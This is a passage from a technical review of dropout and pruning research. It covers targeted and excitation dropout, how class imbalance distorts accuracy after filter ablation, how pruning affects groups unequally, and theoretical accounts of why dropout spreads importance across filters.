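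Later variants of dropout change the shape of what is dropped or how it is chosen. *DropCluster* (2020) drops groups of correlated values, whose shapes differ from map to map. *FocusedDropout for Convolutional Neural Network* (2021) describes Weighted Channel Dropout, an earlier method that is more likely to keep maps with high average activations. *R-Block* (2023) reports better results than other structured forms of dropout on CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet. Higher accuracy in the intact network does not show that it tolerates losing more filters, so these methods would need their own ablation tests.

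### Targeted dropout

Gomez, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Sparse Networks Using Targeted Dropout*, trained networks to prepare them for the removals they planned to make. At each training step, their method ranks the filters in a layer by the size of their weights, selects a fixed share with the smallest weights and drops each one at random. A selected filter is still active sometimes, so its weights can grow if it proves useful.

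They explain the effect with a network made of two separate parts, each able to give the right answer alone, whose outputs are averaged. If training randomly disrupts only the part with smaller weights, that part adds errors without adding anything the other part cannot supply. The network can reduce its loss by shrinking the disrupted part's output towards zero, so removing that part after training does little harm.

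Gomez and colleagues tested this on ResNet-32, a residual network trained on CIFAR-10. After training, they removed the filters with the smallest weights from each layer and measured accuracy without fine-tuning:

| Filters removed | No dropout | Plain dropout, rate 0.25 | Smallest 50% dropped at rate 0.5 | Smallest 75% dropped at rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 92.4% | 92.2% | 89.8% |
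| 10% | 90.1% | 67.5% | 92.0% | 90.2% |
| 30% | 59.9% | 13.5% | 91.3% | 89.9% |
| 50% | 12.6% | 10.0% | 88.4% | 90.1% |
| 60% | 10.7% | 10.0% | 26.6% | 90.1% |
| 70% | 11.7% | 10.0% | 17.4% | 90.0% |
| 80% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.6% | 34.2% |

Targeted dropout protected accuracy until the share of filters removed reached roughly the share targeted in training, after which accuracy collapsed. The protection also depended on the dropout rate. When training targeted the smallest 75% of filters, accuracy after removing half the filters was 90.1% at a rate of 0.9 but only 28.9% at a rate of 0.33. In a layer of 16 filters, 12 are targeted. A rate of 0.9 drops all 12 together in 28% of masks, while a rate of 0.33 does so in about two masks in a million. The higher rate therefore gives the network far more training under conditions close to the final removal.

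Targeted dropout protected the network less on ImageNet. Removing 10% of the filters from a ResNet-102 trained without dropout reduced accuracy from 75.7% to 34.5%. With targeted dropout on half the filters, the same removal reduced accuracy from 74.3% to 67.2%, and removing 40% reduced it to 6.4%. Gomez and colleagues suggest that classifying ImageNet takes much more of the network's capacity, which would leave fewer filters to spare.

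The poor result for plain dropout is harder to explain. It made ResNet-32 more fragile than no dropout at all, whereas the SqueezeNet trained with dropout tolerated the loss of almost half its filters. One important difference is that SqueezeNet's filters were ranked by Shapley value, which comes from testing the network with filters missing, and ResNet-32's were ranked by the size of their weights. A filter with small weights may still be useful, particularly if dropout has spread useful computation across filters. But if training had made ResNet-32 tolerant of randomly losing a quarter of its filters, removing a tenth of them should have done little damage under almost any ranking.

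The form of dropout may be another reason. Gomez and colleagues count a feature map as a unit, which suggests that their plain dropout removes whole maps, but they write out the method only for fully connected layers. If it dropped individual values in the maps, the network never trained with a filter missing. That would explain why dropout gave no protection, but not why the network did worse than one trained without it. The two networks also differ in architecture and dropout rate, and the ResNet-32 comparison has no error bars.

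A poor ranking can make a dropout network look fragile, because removing neurons in that order can do more damage than removing them at random. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) ranked neurons in a small fully connected network by how much their outputs revealed about the class. Removing the lowest-ranked neurons first did more damage than removing random ones, and the effect was strongest after dropout training. Most neurons in the first layer scored lower than any in the second, so this order eliminated much of the first layer. That imbalance cannot explain the ResNet-32 result, because Gomez and colleagues removed the same share of filters from every layer.

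### Dropping the most important units

Targeted dropout makes filters with small weights easier to remove, but it probably increases the network's dependence on the others. Gomez and colleagues did not test this by removing the filters with the largest weights. To protect a network against the loss of its most important units, training would have to drop those units more often.

Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2018), in *Excitation Dropout*, did this in fully connected layers. For each training image, they traced the evidence for the correct class back through the network's positive weights and calculated the share r that passed through each neuron. In a layer of N neurons, they then kept each neuron active with probability

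p = 1 − (1 − P)(N − 1)r / [((1 − P)N − 1)r + P],

where P is the probability of keeping a neuron when all neurons contribute equally. With ten neurons and P = 0.5, a neuron that supplies a tenth of the evidence stays active half the time. One that supplies 30% stays active only 21% of the time, and one that supplies none is never dropped.

Zunino and colleagues compared excitation dropout with no dropout, standard dropout and dropout whose rate increases during training. They trained a small convolutional network on three image collections and fine-tuned VGG16 on frames from videos of human actions, and averaged the results over five networks in each case. They removed neurons from the layer with dropout in three orders: most relevant first, least relevant first and random. In every order, the probability assigned to the correct class fell more slowly with excitation dropout than with the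 other methods.

When they removed the most relevant neurons first, they measured how much they had removed by the share of evidence lost, not the number of neurons. On CIFAR-10, the most relevant neuron supplied an average of 0.3% of the evidence after excitation dropout, compared with 1.1% after standard dropout. Removing the same share of evidence therefore usually means removing more neurons from the excitation-dropout network. Excitation dropout's advantage would probably have been larger if they had counted neurons.

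This is the closest available evidence that dropout can protect against targeted removal if it targets the right units during training. However, the relevance scores differ between images, so the test does not show whether the network would stay accurate without one fixed set of units that matters for every image. The test also covers only fully connected layers. Zunino and colleagues applied the method to whole filters in the last convolutional layer of their small network, and CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 76.9% without dropout to 78.0%. They report no removal test for those filters.

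## Class imbalance and the fall from 60% to 40%

As filters are removed from the SqueezeNet face classifiers, accuracy drops sharply from 60% to 40%, which Ghorbani and Zou attribute to the 60-40 split between the two classes. A network that gives every face the same answer scores 60% if it picks the larger class and 40% if it picks the smaller one, so the drop can come from the network switching between these answers, with no further loss of ability.

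### Accuracy and class shares

Accuracy is an average of the accuracies on each class, weighted by how common the classes are. If the majority class makes up a share π of the test set, and the network correctly classifies a share a₁ of the majority class and a₀ of the minority class, then

A = π a₁ + (1 − π) a₀.

A network that always gives the majority answer has a₁ = 1 and a₀ = 0, so its accuracy is π, the majority-class rate. One that always gives the minority answer has an accuracy of 1 − π. Balanced accuracy, B = (a₁ + a₀)/2, is 50% in both cases. Combining the two definitions gives

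A = B + (π − ½)(a₁ − a₀).

When the default answer switches from the majority class to the minority class, a₁ − a₀ goes from 1 to −1. Balanced accuracy stays the same, but plain accuracy falls by 2π − 1, which is 20 points for a 60-40 split and 90 points for a 95-5 split. This drop cannot occur when all classes are equally common, as in CIFAR-10.

Ablation can cause the switch because fixing a filter at a constant makes the network's output depend less on the input image. As more filters are fixed, the "male" or "female" scores for different faces approach the same number. Each further removal shifts that number slightly, and if it is close to the threshold between the two answers, one more removal can push it across.

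### Shifted scores

A network's accuracy can also be close to 60% or 40% when it can still tell the two classes apart. Suppose it gives each face a score and chooses the majority class if the score is above 0. Within each class, the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is +2 for the majority class and −2 for the minority class. About 2.3% of each class falls on the wrong side of 0, so accuracy is 97.7%, close to the 98.0% of the SqueezeNet trained without dropout.

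If an ablation adds 4 to every score, the means become +6 and +2, and nearly every face ends up above the threshold:

A = 0.6 × 1.000 + 0.4 × 0.023 = 0.609.

If it subtracts 4 instead, the means become −2 and −6:

A = 0.6 × 0.023 + 0.4 × 1.000 = 0.414.

Neither shift brings the two classes closer together, so the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve doesn't change. This area is the probability that a random face from the majority class scores higher than a random face from the minority class, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't affect the difference between them. That difference has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of √2, so the area is Φ(4/√2) = 0.998, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Moving the threshold from 0 to +4 or −4, to match the shift, restores accuracy to 97.7% without changing any filters.

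The table compares the shifted networks with two networks that give every face the same score and so cannot tell the classes apart. The last column shows the usual training loss, treating the score as the log-odds of the majority class.

| Network | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | ROC area | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0.998 | 0.18 |
| All scores raised by 4 | 60.9% | 51.1% | 0.998 | 0.88 |
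| All scores lowered by 4 | 41.4% | 51.1% | 0.998 | 1.31 |
| Every face scores +1 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Every face scores −1 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 0.5 | 0.91 |

A fall in accuracy from about 60% to about 40% could come from a lost ability to tell the classes apart or from a misplaced threshold. A direct fall is easier to explain if the ability had already gone, because a constant score that drifts below the threshold takes accuracy straight from 60% to 40%. If the classes stayed apart while the scores moved from +4 to −4 in small steps, accuracy would climb back to 97.7% on the way. But a single removal could also shift the scores that far at once. The published curves show only accuracy, so we cannot tell from them how much of the earlier fall, from 98% to 60%, was due to lost ability and how much to a misplaced threshold. Refitting the threshold, a single number, after each removal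 would have separated the two.

### Credit for a switch

Importance scores based on accuracy have the same problem. In the example, a filter whose removal lowers every score by 4 has a leave-one-out score of 56.4 points, while one whose removal raises every score by 4 has a leave-one-out score of 36.8 points. The two removals shift the scores by the same amount in opposite directions, and the leave-one-out scores differ by almost 20 points only because one class is more common.

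The same happens when Shapley values are sampled. If removing a filter switches a network that can't tell the classes apart from the majority answer to the minority answer, the algorithm records a contribution of 0.2, or 20 points, for that filter in that round. If this happens in one round in 1,000, it adds 0.02 points to the filter's estimated value, which is more than the average filter's entire value of about 0.013 points. The reverse switch is recorded as −0.2, so the same effect can make a filter look harmful.

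Ghorbani and Zou limited this effect, perhaps deliberately, by setting SqueezeNet's early-truncation threshold at 60%, which is also the majority-class rate, so switches after that point don't count. But the algorithm checks accuracy before each removal, so a filter whose removal takes the network from just above 60% to 40% is still credited with the 20 points. The total credited in that round is then about 58 points of accuracy instead of 38. Sampling noise makes this more likely. If each test used 128 random faces, as for Inception-v3, the share of majority-class faces would vary with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, and a network that always gave the majority answer would stay above the threshold on about half of the batches.

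The threshold can also end a round too soon. A network whose scores have all dropped by 4 is only 41% accurate, so the algorithm treats it as dead, although it still separates the classes almost perfectly. The filters responsible for that separation get no credit in the round.

### Alternatives to accuracy

Balanced accuracy would give a network 50% whichever class it always predicts, so switching from one constant answer to the other would not change the score. It would not reveal that a network whose outputs have shifted can still separate the classes, because it depends on the decision threshold as much as accuracy does. It can also hide which class got worse, since accuracies of 90% and 60% on the two classes give the same score as 75% on both. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists this weakness and the measure's insensitivity to how often a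 positive answer is correct.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example of that second weakness. A classifier that detects 68% of positive cases and correctly clears 96% of negative ones has a balanced accuracy of 82%. If half of all cases are positive, 94% of its positive answers are correct, but if only 5% are positive, that share falls to about 47%. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which covers detecting early oesophageal cancer, warns that balanced accuracy may overstate clinical usefulness when few cases are positive, because even a low rate of false positives can produce an unmanageable number of false alarms.

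Recall on each class, the share of its images that the network classifies correctly, shows which classes were damaged. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, advises reporting results per class because a combined measure can hide poor performance on one of them. However, recall on a single class is a risky basis for ranking filters, because a network that labels every picture "zebra" has perfect recall on zebras. Ghorbani and Zou ranked their class-specific filters by recall. Overall accuracy remained largely intact after the removals, so the network was not giving every image the same label, but some removals may only have lowered the zebra score by the same amount on every image.

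The area under the ROC curve is the only measure in the table that distinguishes a network that has lost the ability to tell two classes apart from one whose outputs have shifted towards one class. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) stresses that the area has the same probabilistic meaning however rare one class is. But a network in use has a fixed threshold, so it can have a perfect ROC area and still answer "female" for every face. The area also applies to only two classes at a time, so an ImageNet network would need 1,000 areas, one for each class against the rest.

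Loss needs no threshold and responds to changes too small to alter any answer, but it penalises confident mistakes heavily. In the table, the network whose scores have risen by 4 has a higher loss than one that gives every face a score of +1, although only the first separates the classes. Loss also depends on class shares, which is why raising and lowering the scores by the same amount gives 0.88 and 1.31. For a two-class network like SqueezeNet, plotting recall on both classes next to the ROC area would be enough to identify the kind of damage.

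### Damage to rare groups

Class imbalance can also hide damage to particular groups of people. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained ResNet-18 on CelebA to recognise blond hair. They deleted the smallest individual weights in stages during training, so their networks could adapt, which ablated networks cannot do. Deleting 95% of the weights reduced accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. Their error rates imply that about 13% of the test faces are blond, so always answering "not blond" would score about 87%. The network lost about a sixth of its advantage over that baseline.

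Blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images, compared with 14% for blond women. Hooker and colleagues emphasise the rise in false positives, people whom the network wrongly calls blond:

| Error | Intact | 95% of weights deleted | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, men | 0.93% | 1.39% | 49.5% |
| False positives, women | 4.12% | 4.39% | 6.3% |
| Blond men missed | 62.65% | 67.92% | 8.4% |
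| Blond women missed | 19.09% | 26.78% | 40.3% |
| All errors, men | 2.37% | 2.95% | 24.5% |
| All errors, women | 7.15% | 8.92% | 24.7% |

The first two rows support the conclusion that pruning sacrifices rare groups to preserve overall accuracy, but the others don't. Missed blonds increased more among women than among men, and total errors rose by almost the same proportion in both groups. The large relative increase for men also starts from a very low rate and amounts to less than half a percentage point.

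The majority-class rate explains part of this. Only about 2.3% of the men in the test set are blond, so answering "not blond" for every man would be about as accurate as the intact network. That network already missed most blond men, so its recall on them had comparatively little room to fall. The evidence on age is more consistent. The total error rate rose from 5.73% to 7.78% on older faces, which are roughly a quarter of the test set, and from 5.17% to 6.23% on young ones. False positives and missed blonds also both rose more on older faces.

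The length of training may also matter. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) repeated this kind of pruning on CelebA and chose long training runs because they gave higher accuracy and less bias.

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, found a clearer difference between groups. They trained ResNet-18 to classify faces by ethnicity, deleted its smallest weights, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. Accuracy on the White group, 42% of the data, hardly changed and rose under heavy pruning. Accuracy on the group labelled "Others", 7% of the data, started much lower and dropped sharply.

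They explain the difference with an upper limit on R(a), the increase in a group's average loss. If pruning changes the weights by Δ, then

R(a) ≤ ‖g_a‖ · ‖Δ‖ + ½ λ_a ‖Δ‖² + smaller terms,

where g_a is the gradient of the group's loss and λ_a is the greatest curvature of that loss. Both tend to be larger for small groups and groups the network classifies poorly:

- Training ends where the gradients of all the groups, weighted by group size, cancel out. With only two groups, the smaller one must therefore have the larger gradient. In a 42-to-7 split it would be six times as large, so the same change in the weights could raise that group's loss much faster.
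- Curvature depends partly on f(1 − f), where f is the predicted probability of a class. This is 0.25 for an undecided prediction and about 0.01 for one made with 99% confidence. Groups with many faces near the decision boundary are therefore more vulnerable.

The formula gives only an upper bound on how much each group can lose, so a group with a higher bound doesn't necessarily lose more. It is also most reliable when the weights change little, but heavy pruning changes them a lot. The groups in this task are also the classes, so if pruning made the network answer "White" more often, accuracy would rise on the White group and fall on the others, as in the shifted-score example. We can't tell from recall alone how much of the result comes from such a shift.

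Tran and colleagues reduced the disparity by training the network to have similar losses on all groups. In one test on a small convolutional network, using this method after 90% pruning cut the gap between the best and worst age groups from 13.4 to 5.0 points, but overall accuracy also fell, from 55.9% to 47.2%. At 70% pruning, the gap grew slightly with the method.

Pruning can harm some classes more than others even when all classes are equally common in the data. In *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, Good, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained 30 networks for each combination of architecture and dataset, using balanced datasets such as CIFAR-10. They measured each class's recall relative to overall accuracy, (recall − accuracy)/accuracy, before and after pruning and fine-tuning. If two classes have recalls of 90% and 70% before pruning and 70%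 and 50% afterwards, the gap stays at 20 points, but each class's relative deviation from the average grows from 1/8 to 1/6.

Moderate pruning narrowed these deviations, but heavy pruning widened them, so classes already below average fell further behind. Random pruning did not widen the deviations at any level, even though it also reduces accuracy. The widening therefore depends on which weights are deleted, and a general loss of accuracy cannot explain it.

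### Damage from the pruning method

Some of the harm to particular classes is avoidable. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) studied a small convolutional network that sorts internet traffic into 34 types, 33 of them attacks. He deleted the smallest 80% of the weights in every layer and fine-tuned the rest. In five independently trained networks, average accuracy fell from 70.8% to 55.2%, and 17 of the 34 classes had substantial losses.

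By F1 score, pruning slightly improved the network on the simpler task of telling attacks from harmless traffic. The score, which combines recall on attacks with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.969 to 0.972. But balanced accuracy fell from 81.8% to 58.5%, because the pruned network raised false alarms on 82.1% of harmless traffic, up from 32.1%. The published rates imply that attacks make up about 95% of the records. By the formula above, plain accuracy on this task would have risen slightly, from about 94% to 95%, as the network came closer to labelling all traffic as an attack.

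As in the shifted-score example, the network had kept most of its ability. Simple classifiers trained on its last hidden layer could still recognise every collapsed class tested, with ROC areas above 0.9. Retraining only the output layer raised the average F1 score over the 34 classes from 0.271 to 0.526, close to the original 0.542.

Biswas traced the problem to the first layer, which has 192 weights. Deleting 80% of them disconnected 29 of the layer's 64 filters from the input, and after fine-tuning, some of the stored batch-normalisation averages were wrong. Recomputing those averages on unlabelled data, without changing the weights, recovered most of the loss. *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (2025) describes a similar repair for image classifiers. In Biswas's network, leaving the first layer intact prevented most of the damage and reduced the number of badly affected classes from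 17 to 2. This result comes from one preprint on traffic data, and the network's first layer is unusually small, so larger image networks may behave differently. But it shows that uneven losses after pruning don't always mean that the network lacked the capacity to handle every class.

Other recent work supports both explanations. *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (2026) proves that, in a simplified network trained without labels, particular neurons come to represent the features of rare groups, and deleting small weights can eliminate them. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of speech systems, reports that pruning can remove misleading cues about a speaker's group, but that deleting more than half of the weights in a spoken-keyword recognition system sharply increased the gap between female and male speakers.

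### Removing filters to reduce bias

Removing filters can also help a group. When Ghorbani and Zou removed filters from the face classifier to repair it, accuracy on Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9% and average accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. They chose the filters on half of the images in PPB (the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark), which represents Black women, Black men, white women and white men about equally, and tested the network on the other half.

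Accuracy also rose substantially for white women and fell only a little on CelebA. Ghorbani and Zou did not retrain the network, so the repair is evidence that its existing filters could support much better classification of Black women's faces.

The averages suggest that the network got worse at classifying men as it got better at classifying women. If the four groups are equal in size, the 27.2-point gain for Black women raises the average by 6.8 points, which is the entire reported increase. The other three groups therefore had no net gain, and since white women did better, men must have done worse by a similar amount. Moving the threshold so that the network predicted "female" more often would produce the same pattern. Ghorbani and Zou did not compare their repair with a simple change of threshold, so it is unclear whether removing filters achieved anything more.

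Their performance measure was also average accuracy, which does not directly penalise differences between groups. By the additivity axiom, a filter's value on PPB is the average of its values for the four groups. A filter worth −0.4 points for Black women and +0.1 for each of the other groups has an average value of only −0.025, so it could go unnoticed in the ranking. A filter worth −0.1 for every group would rank as four times as harmful, although it does not widen the gap. Calculating the values separately for each group would distinguish the two filters.

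No later study appears to have repeated the PPB experiment, but similar methods followed. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes two methods from 2025 that adjust existing detectors of faked images without retraining them. Bias Pruning with Fair Activations suppresses activations that contribute to unequal errors. Fair-FLIP reduces the final-layer weight of features whose activations vary most between groups, a milder change than removing them.

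Whether removing channels makes a classifier fairer can depend on how fairness is defined. *Enhancing Fairness in Skin Lesion Classification for Medical Diagnosis Using Prune Learning* (2025) reports that removing 229 channels from a skin-lesion classifier raised accuracy by 1% and narrowed the gap between skin tones in how often the classifier correctly ruled out the condition. But the removal worsened two other fairness measures, which take account of how often the classifier detects the condition in each group.

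## Why dropout spreads importance across filters

Ghorbani and Zou suggested that dropout makes a network more robust by encouraging redundancy. Mathematical studies suggest that dropout can even out the sizes of units' contributions, make units depend less on one another, and make units more alike. A network can have any one of these properties without the other two, and they don't all protect it against the same removals.

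### A penalty on large contributions

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, analysed a network with one hidden layer and no ReLUs, which is simple enough to solve exactly. Hidden unit i takes the dot product of the input x with its incoming weights v_i, then multiplies the result by its outgoing weights u_i. The network's output is the sum of these contributions, u_i(v_i · x), over all hidden units.

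At a dropout rate of p, the random factor on each contribution, either 0 or 1/(1 − p), has a mean of 1 and a variance of p/(1 − p). The expected squared error is therefore that of the intact network plus the variance of the output, and the variances of the units add up because dropout switches them off independently. If the inputs are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1, the result is

expected dropout loss = ordinary loss + λ Σ_i ‖u_i‖² ‖v_i‖², with λ = p/(1 − p),

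where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The penalty is the average extra error from switching units off at random. Its weight λ is about 0.11 at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 1 at a rate of 0.5.

Because the penalty squares each product ‖u_i‖‖v_i‖, it is lowest for a given total when the products are equal. At λ = 1, four units with products of 4, 0, 0 and 0 have a penalty of 16, while four units with products of 1 each have a penalty of only 4. When the contributions all point in the same direction, removing the largest one eliminates the whole output in the unequal network and a quarter of it in the equal one.

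Mianjy and colleagues proved that every network that minimises the dropout loss has the same product for all its hidden units. The proof relies on the fact that a linear network can mix its hidden units in many ways without changing its output. At least one of these equivalent networks has equal products, and its penalty is lower than that of any network with unequal products. In their simulations with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and 20 or 80 hidden units, the differences between units disappeared quickly during training, and faster at higher λ.

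Equal units need not be copies. Suppose a network with two inputs, two outputs and two hidden units should output three times the first input and an unchanged second input. The table compares three solutions at a dropout rate of 0.5:

| Hidden units | Products | Ordinary loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for each input | 3 and 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Two different mixtures of both inputs | 2 and 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
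| Two copies that use only the first input | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The weights of the two mixtures point in directions 60° apart, so these units have equal products without being copies. But the copies have the lowest total and, by the formula of Mianjy and colleagues, are the best solution at this dropout rate, even though the network then ignores the second input. At a rate of 0.2, the best solution keeps both inputs, and the weights of its two units point about 51° apart.

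Dropout in a linear network creates redundancy partly by discarding weak patterns, which leaves fewer for the layer to represent. Once the layer has more units than patterns, some units' outputs can be reconstructed from the others. The loss of weak patterns may be one reason heavy dropout can reduce the accuracy of an intact network.

The theorem does not apply directly to the filters of an image classifier. It assumes squared error and a single hidden layer, and the proof fails with ReLUs because mixing units before a ReLU changes what the network computes. In addition, the product of the norms measures the size of a unit's contribution, which can differ from the accuracy the network would lose without that unit.

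### Interactions between units

In a linear network, each unit adds the same amount to the output whichever other units are active. ReLUs and later layers can make one unit's contribution depend on another's. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, argued that dropout weakens this dependence. They defined the interaction between units i and j as the change in unit i's Shapley value when unit j is always active instead of always absent:

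I(i, j) = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i,j}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] · [f(S ∪ {i, j}) − f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S ∪ {j}) + f(S)].

Here f(S) is usually the network's score for the correct class when only the units in S are active and the others output zero. The interaction between two units is positive if each adds more to the score when the other is active, and negative if each adds less. The strength of the interaction is its absolute value.

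The argument that dropout weakens interactions starts from groups of units that have an effect only when all their members are active. Take a pair of units and ten others, and suppose dropout removes five of the ten. The table shows how many groups containing the pair are still complete:

| Other units in the group | Groups before dropout | Groups after dropout | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
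| 1 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 2 | 45 | 10 | 22% |
| 3 | 120 | 10 | 8% |
| 4 | 210 | 5 | 2% |

Dropout reduces how often a pair acts together with others, especially in large groups. Losing those groups weakens the pair's overall interaction if most of the groups' effects have the same sign, as Zhang and colleagues assume. If positive and negative effects had been cancelling out, losing some could strengthen the interaction instead.

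This argument compares one network with and without some of its units, so it shows only that dropout disrupts interactions during a training step. Experiments are needed to show whether the final weights produce weaker interactions once every unit is active again.

Zhang and colleagues trained AlexNet and VGG-11 on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, with dropout before the third convolutional layer. They divided interaction strength by the range of the network's scores so that smaller outputs alone would not look like weaker interactions.

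| Dropout rate | AlexNet interaction (×10⁻⁷) | AlexNet accuracy | VGG-11 interaction (×10⁻⁷) | VGG-11 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.73 | 66.2% | 9.26 | 61.9% |
| 0.1 | 15.90 | 67.1% | 9.21 | 61.7% |
| 0.3 | 8.77 | 66.6% | 9.15 | 61.5% |
| 0.5 | 8.39 | 67.5% | 8.01 | 60.9% |
| 0.7 | 5.24 | 66.1% | 6.17 | 58.1% |
| 0.9 | 3.93 | 57.0% | 2.69 | 28.5% |

Dropout consistently reduced interaction strength, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the network. A dropout rate of 0.5 reduced it by 61% in AlexNet but only 14% in VGG-11. The largest reduction in VGG-11 came at a rate of 0.9, when the network had learned little. These results are for individual activations, so whole filters might behave differently.

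Penalising interactions directly worked better than dropout. At a suitable penalty weight, AlexNet's interaction strength fell to 0.50 × 10⁻⁷ and its accuracy rose to 70.0%. The experiment shows that weak interactions are compatible with good accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether they also protect a network against ablation.

Zhang and colleagues gave 5% of the training images wrong labels and trained networks until they fitted almost all of them. Interactions between regions of an image were 68% stronger for the mislabelled images than for ordinary ones on MNIST, 81% stronger on CelebA and 12% stronger on Tiny ImageNet. If memorised answers also depend on stronger interactions between filters, this would help explain why, in the ablation experiments, networks that memorise lose accuracy sooner when filters are removed at random.

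Zhang and colleagues warn that dropout and batch normalisation often work badly together, citing *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift* (2019). Dropout makes activations more variable in training than in testing. At a rate of 0.5, for example, an activation with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 has a variance of 3 during training. A batch normalisation layer after dropout stores this larger variance and still uses it at test time, when the activations vary less.

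Their own results support the warning only weakly. Dropout lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 48.8% to 47.4% on Tiny ImageNet and from 92.7% to 92.1% on CelebA, but it raised ResNet-34's from 45.6% to 46.0% on Tiny ImageNet. It also reduced accuracy in several VGG networks, which they do not describe as using batch normalisation. In *Implicit regularization of dropout*, Zhang and Xu (2022) found that dropout raised a ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 34.1% to 54.7%. The combination can therefore work, and an accuracy loss after adding dropout to a residual network may have other causes.

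Even if dropout weakens interactions, it may do so mainly when many units are missing. At a dropout rate of 0.5, every set of active units is equally likely. Zhang and colleagues point out that the Banzhaf value, an alternative to the Shapley value, also weights all sets equally. In a network with 2,976 filters, about 99.7% of the possible sets contain between 1,406 and 1,570 filters. An ablation curve starts with all 2,976 filters active, which practically never happens during dropout training.

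### Clustering into near-copies

Zhang and Xu showed that the penalty found by Mianjy and colleagues does not require linear units. If dropout acts on the last hidden layer and the loss is half the mean squared error, the expected dropout loss for a network with one output is the ordinary loss plus

(λ/2n) Σ_images Σ_units (contribution)²,

where n is the number of training images. To test how much of dropout's benefit comes from this term, they trained networks on 1,000 MNIST images. Test accuracy was 79% with neither dropout nor the penalty, and above 88% with either one.

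The penalty can favour copies over specialists. Suppose a network with two ReLU units must output 2 when the input is 0 and 4 when the input is 1. Both solutions below fit the two training examples perfectly:

| | Contributions of unit 1 | Contributions of unit 2 | Sum of squares | Outputs without unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 2 and 0 | 0 and 4 | 20 | 0 and 4 |
| Copies | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 10 | 1 and 2 |

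Each specialist handles one input, so removing it eliminates the output for that input, while removing a copy halves both outputs. A classifier chooses the class with the highest score, so halving every score would not change its answers.

This also explains why equal units in a linear network are only sometimes copies of each other. The penalty is lowest when every unit supplies an equal share of the whole output. The units can all be copies if a single unit can produce the required pattern, but they have to differ if the task needs several patterns, because no unit can produce them all.

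Zhang and Xu proved a limited version of the clustering result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one-dimensional inputs. A ReLU unit's output has a kink where the unit switches on. Suppose two units switch on in the same direction, at different points between the same two neighbouring training inputs. Except in the outermost intervals, a tiny change in the weights can reduce the penalty without affecting the fit to the training data. Dropout therefore pushes their kinks together. Zhang and Xu note that clustering does not occur with a single training example.

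In experiments that went further than their proof, Zhang and Xu trained networks with 1,000 hidden units using tanh, a smooth activation function, and large starting weights that normally change little during training. Without dropout the weights stayed close to where they began, but with dropout they gathered in a few directions. Training on random batches of two examples did not produce clear clusters, so noise in training is not enough to cause them. Clusters did form when Zhang and Xu added dropout, or the penalty alone, to a network that had already fitted its data.

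They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In each layer they counted the fewest directions needed so that every filter's weights had a similarity above 0.95 with at least one direction. With dropout, this number was smaller relative to the number of filters, which is evidence that clustering extends to convolutional networks. Filters with similar weights produce similar maps only if the weights also match in sign, because ReLU filters with opposite weights respond to different images.

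Filters can also cluster without dropout. In *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025) trained a network with one convolutional layer of 32 filters on MNIST, starting from very small weights. After training, the filters had gathered around two opposite directions, and their outputs were even more clearly grouped than their weights. They also found clear clusters in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, but much weaker ones in the first. If other networks also have fewer near-copies in their early layers, this would help to explain why Inception-v3's highest-ranked filters were more common in those layers.

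*An ETF view of Dropout regularization* (2018) conjectures, without proof, that dropout favours filters whose directions are spread as far apart as possible, rather than copies of one another. The conjecture concerns a linear encoder that loses some of its outputs at random, followed by a decoder that knows which outputs are missing and recalculates its answer from the rest. In an experiment with 75 inputs and 150 encoder outputs, training to reduce the reconstruction error also reduced the greatest similarity between any two filters. The paper also cites earlier work in which dropout made features less correlated.

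Spreading out can be better than copying in this case. If the 150 outputs are 75 pairs of copies, a dropout rate of 0.3 deletes both members of a pair 9% of the time, so the decoder loses about 7 of the 75 inputs. If the outputs are 150 different mixtures, about 105 remain, and almost any 75 of them are enough to recover every input, so the mixtures are redundant even though no two are near-copies.

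An ordinary network is closer to the case Zhang and Xu studied, because the next layer applies the same weights whichever filters are missing. Later layers may still compensate for some of the missing filters, so a search for pairs of similar filters could underestimate how redundant a dropout network is.

### What protects against random and targeted removal

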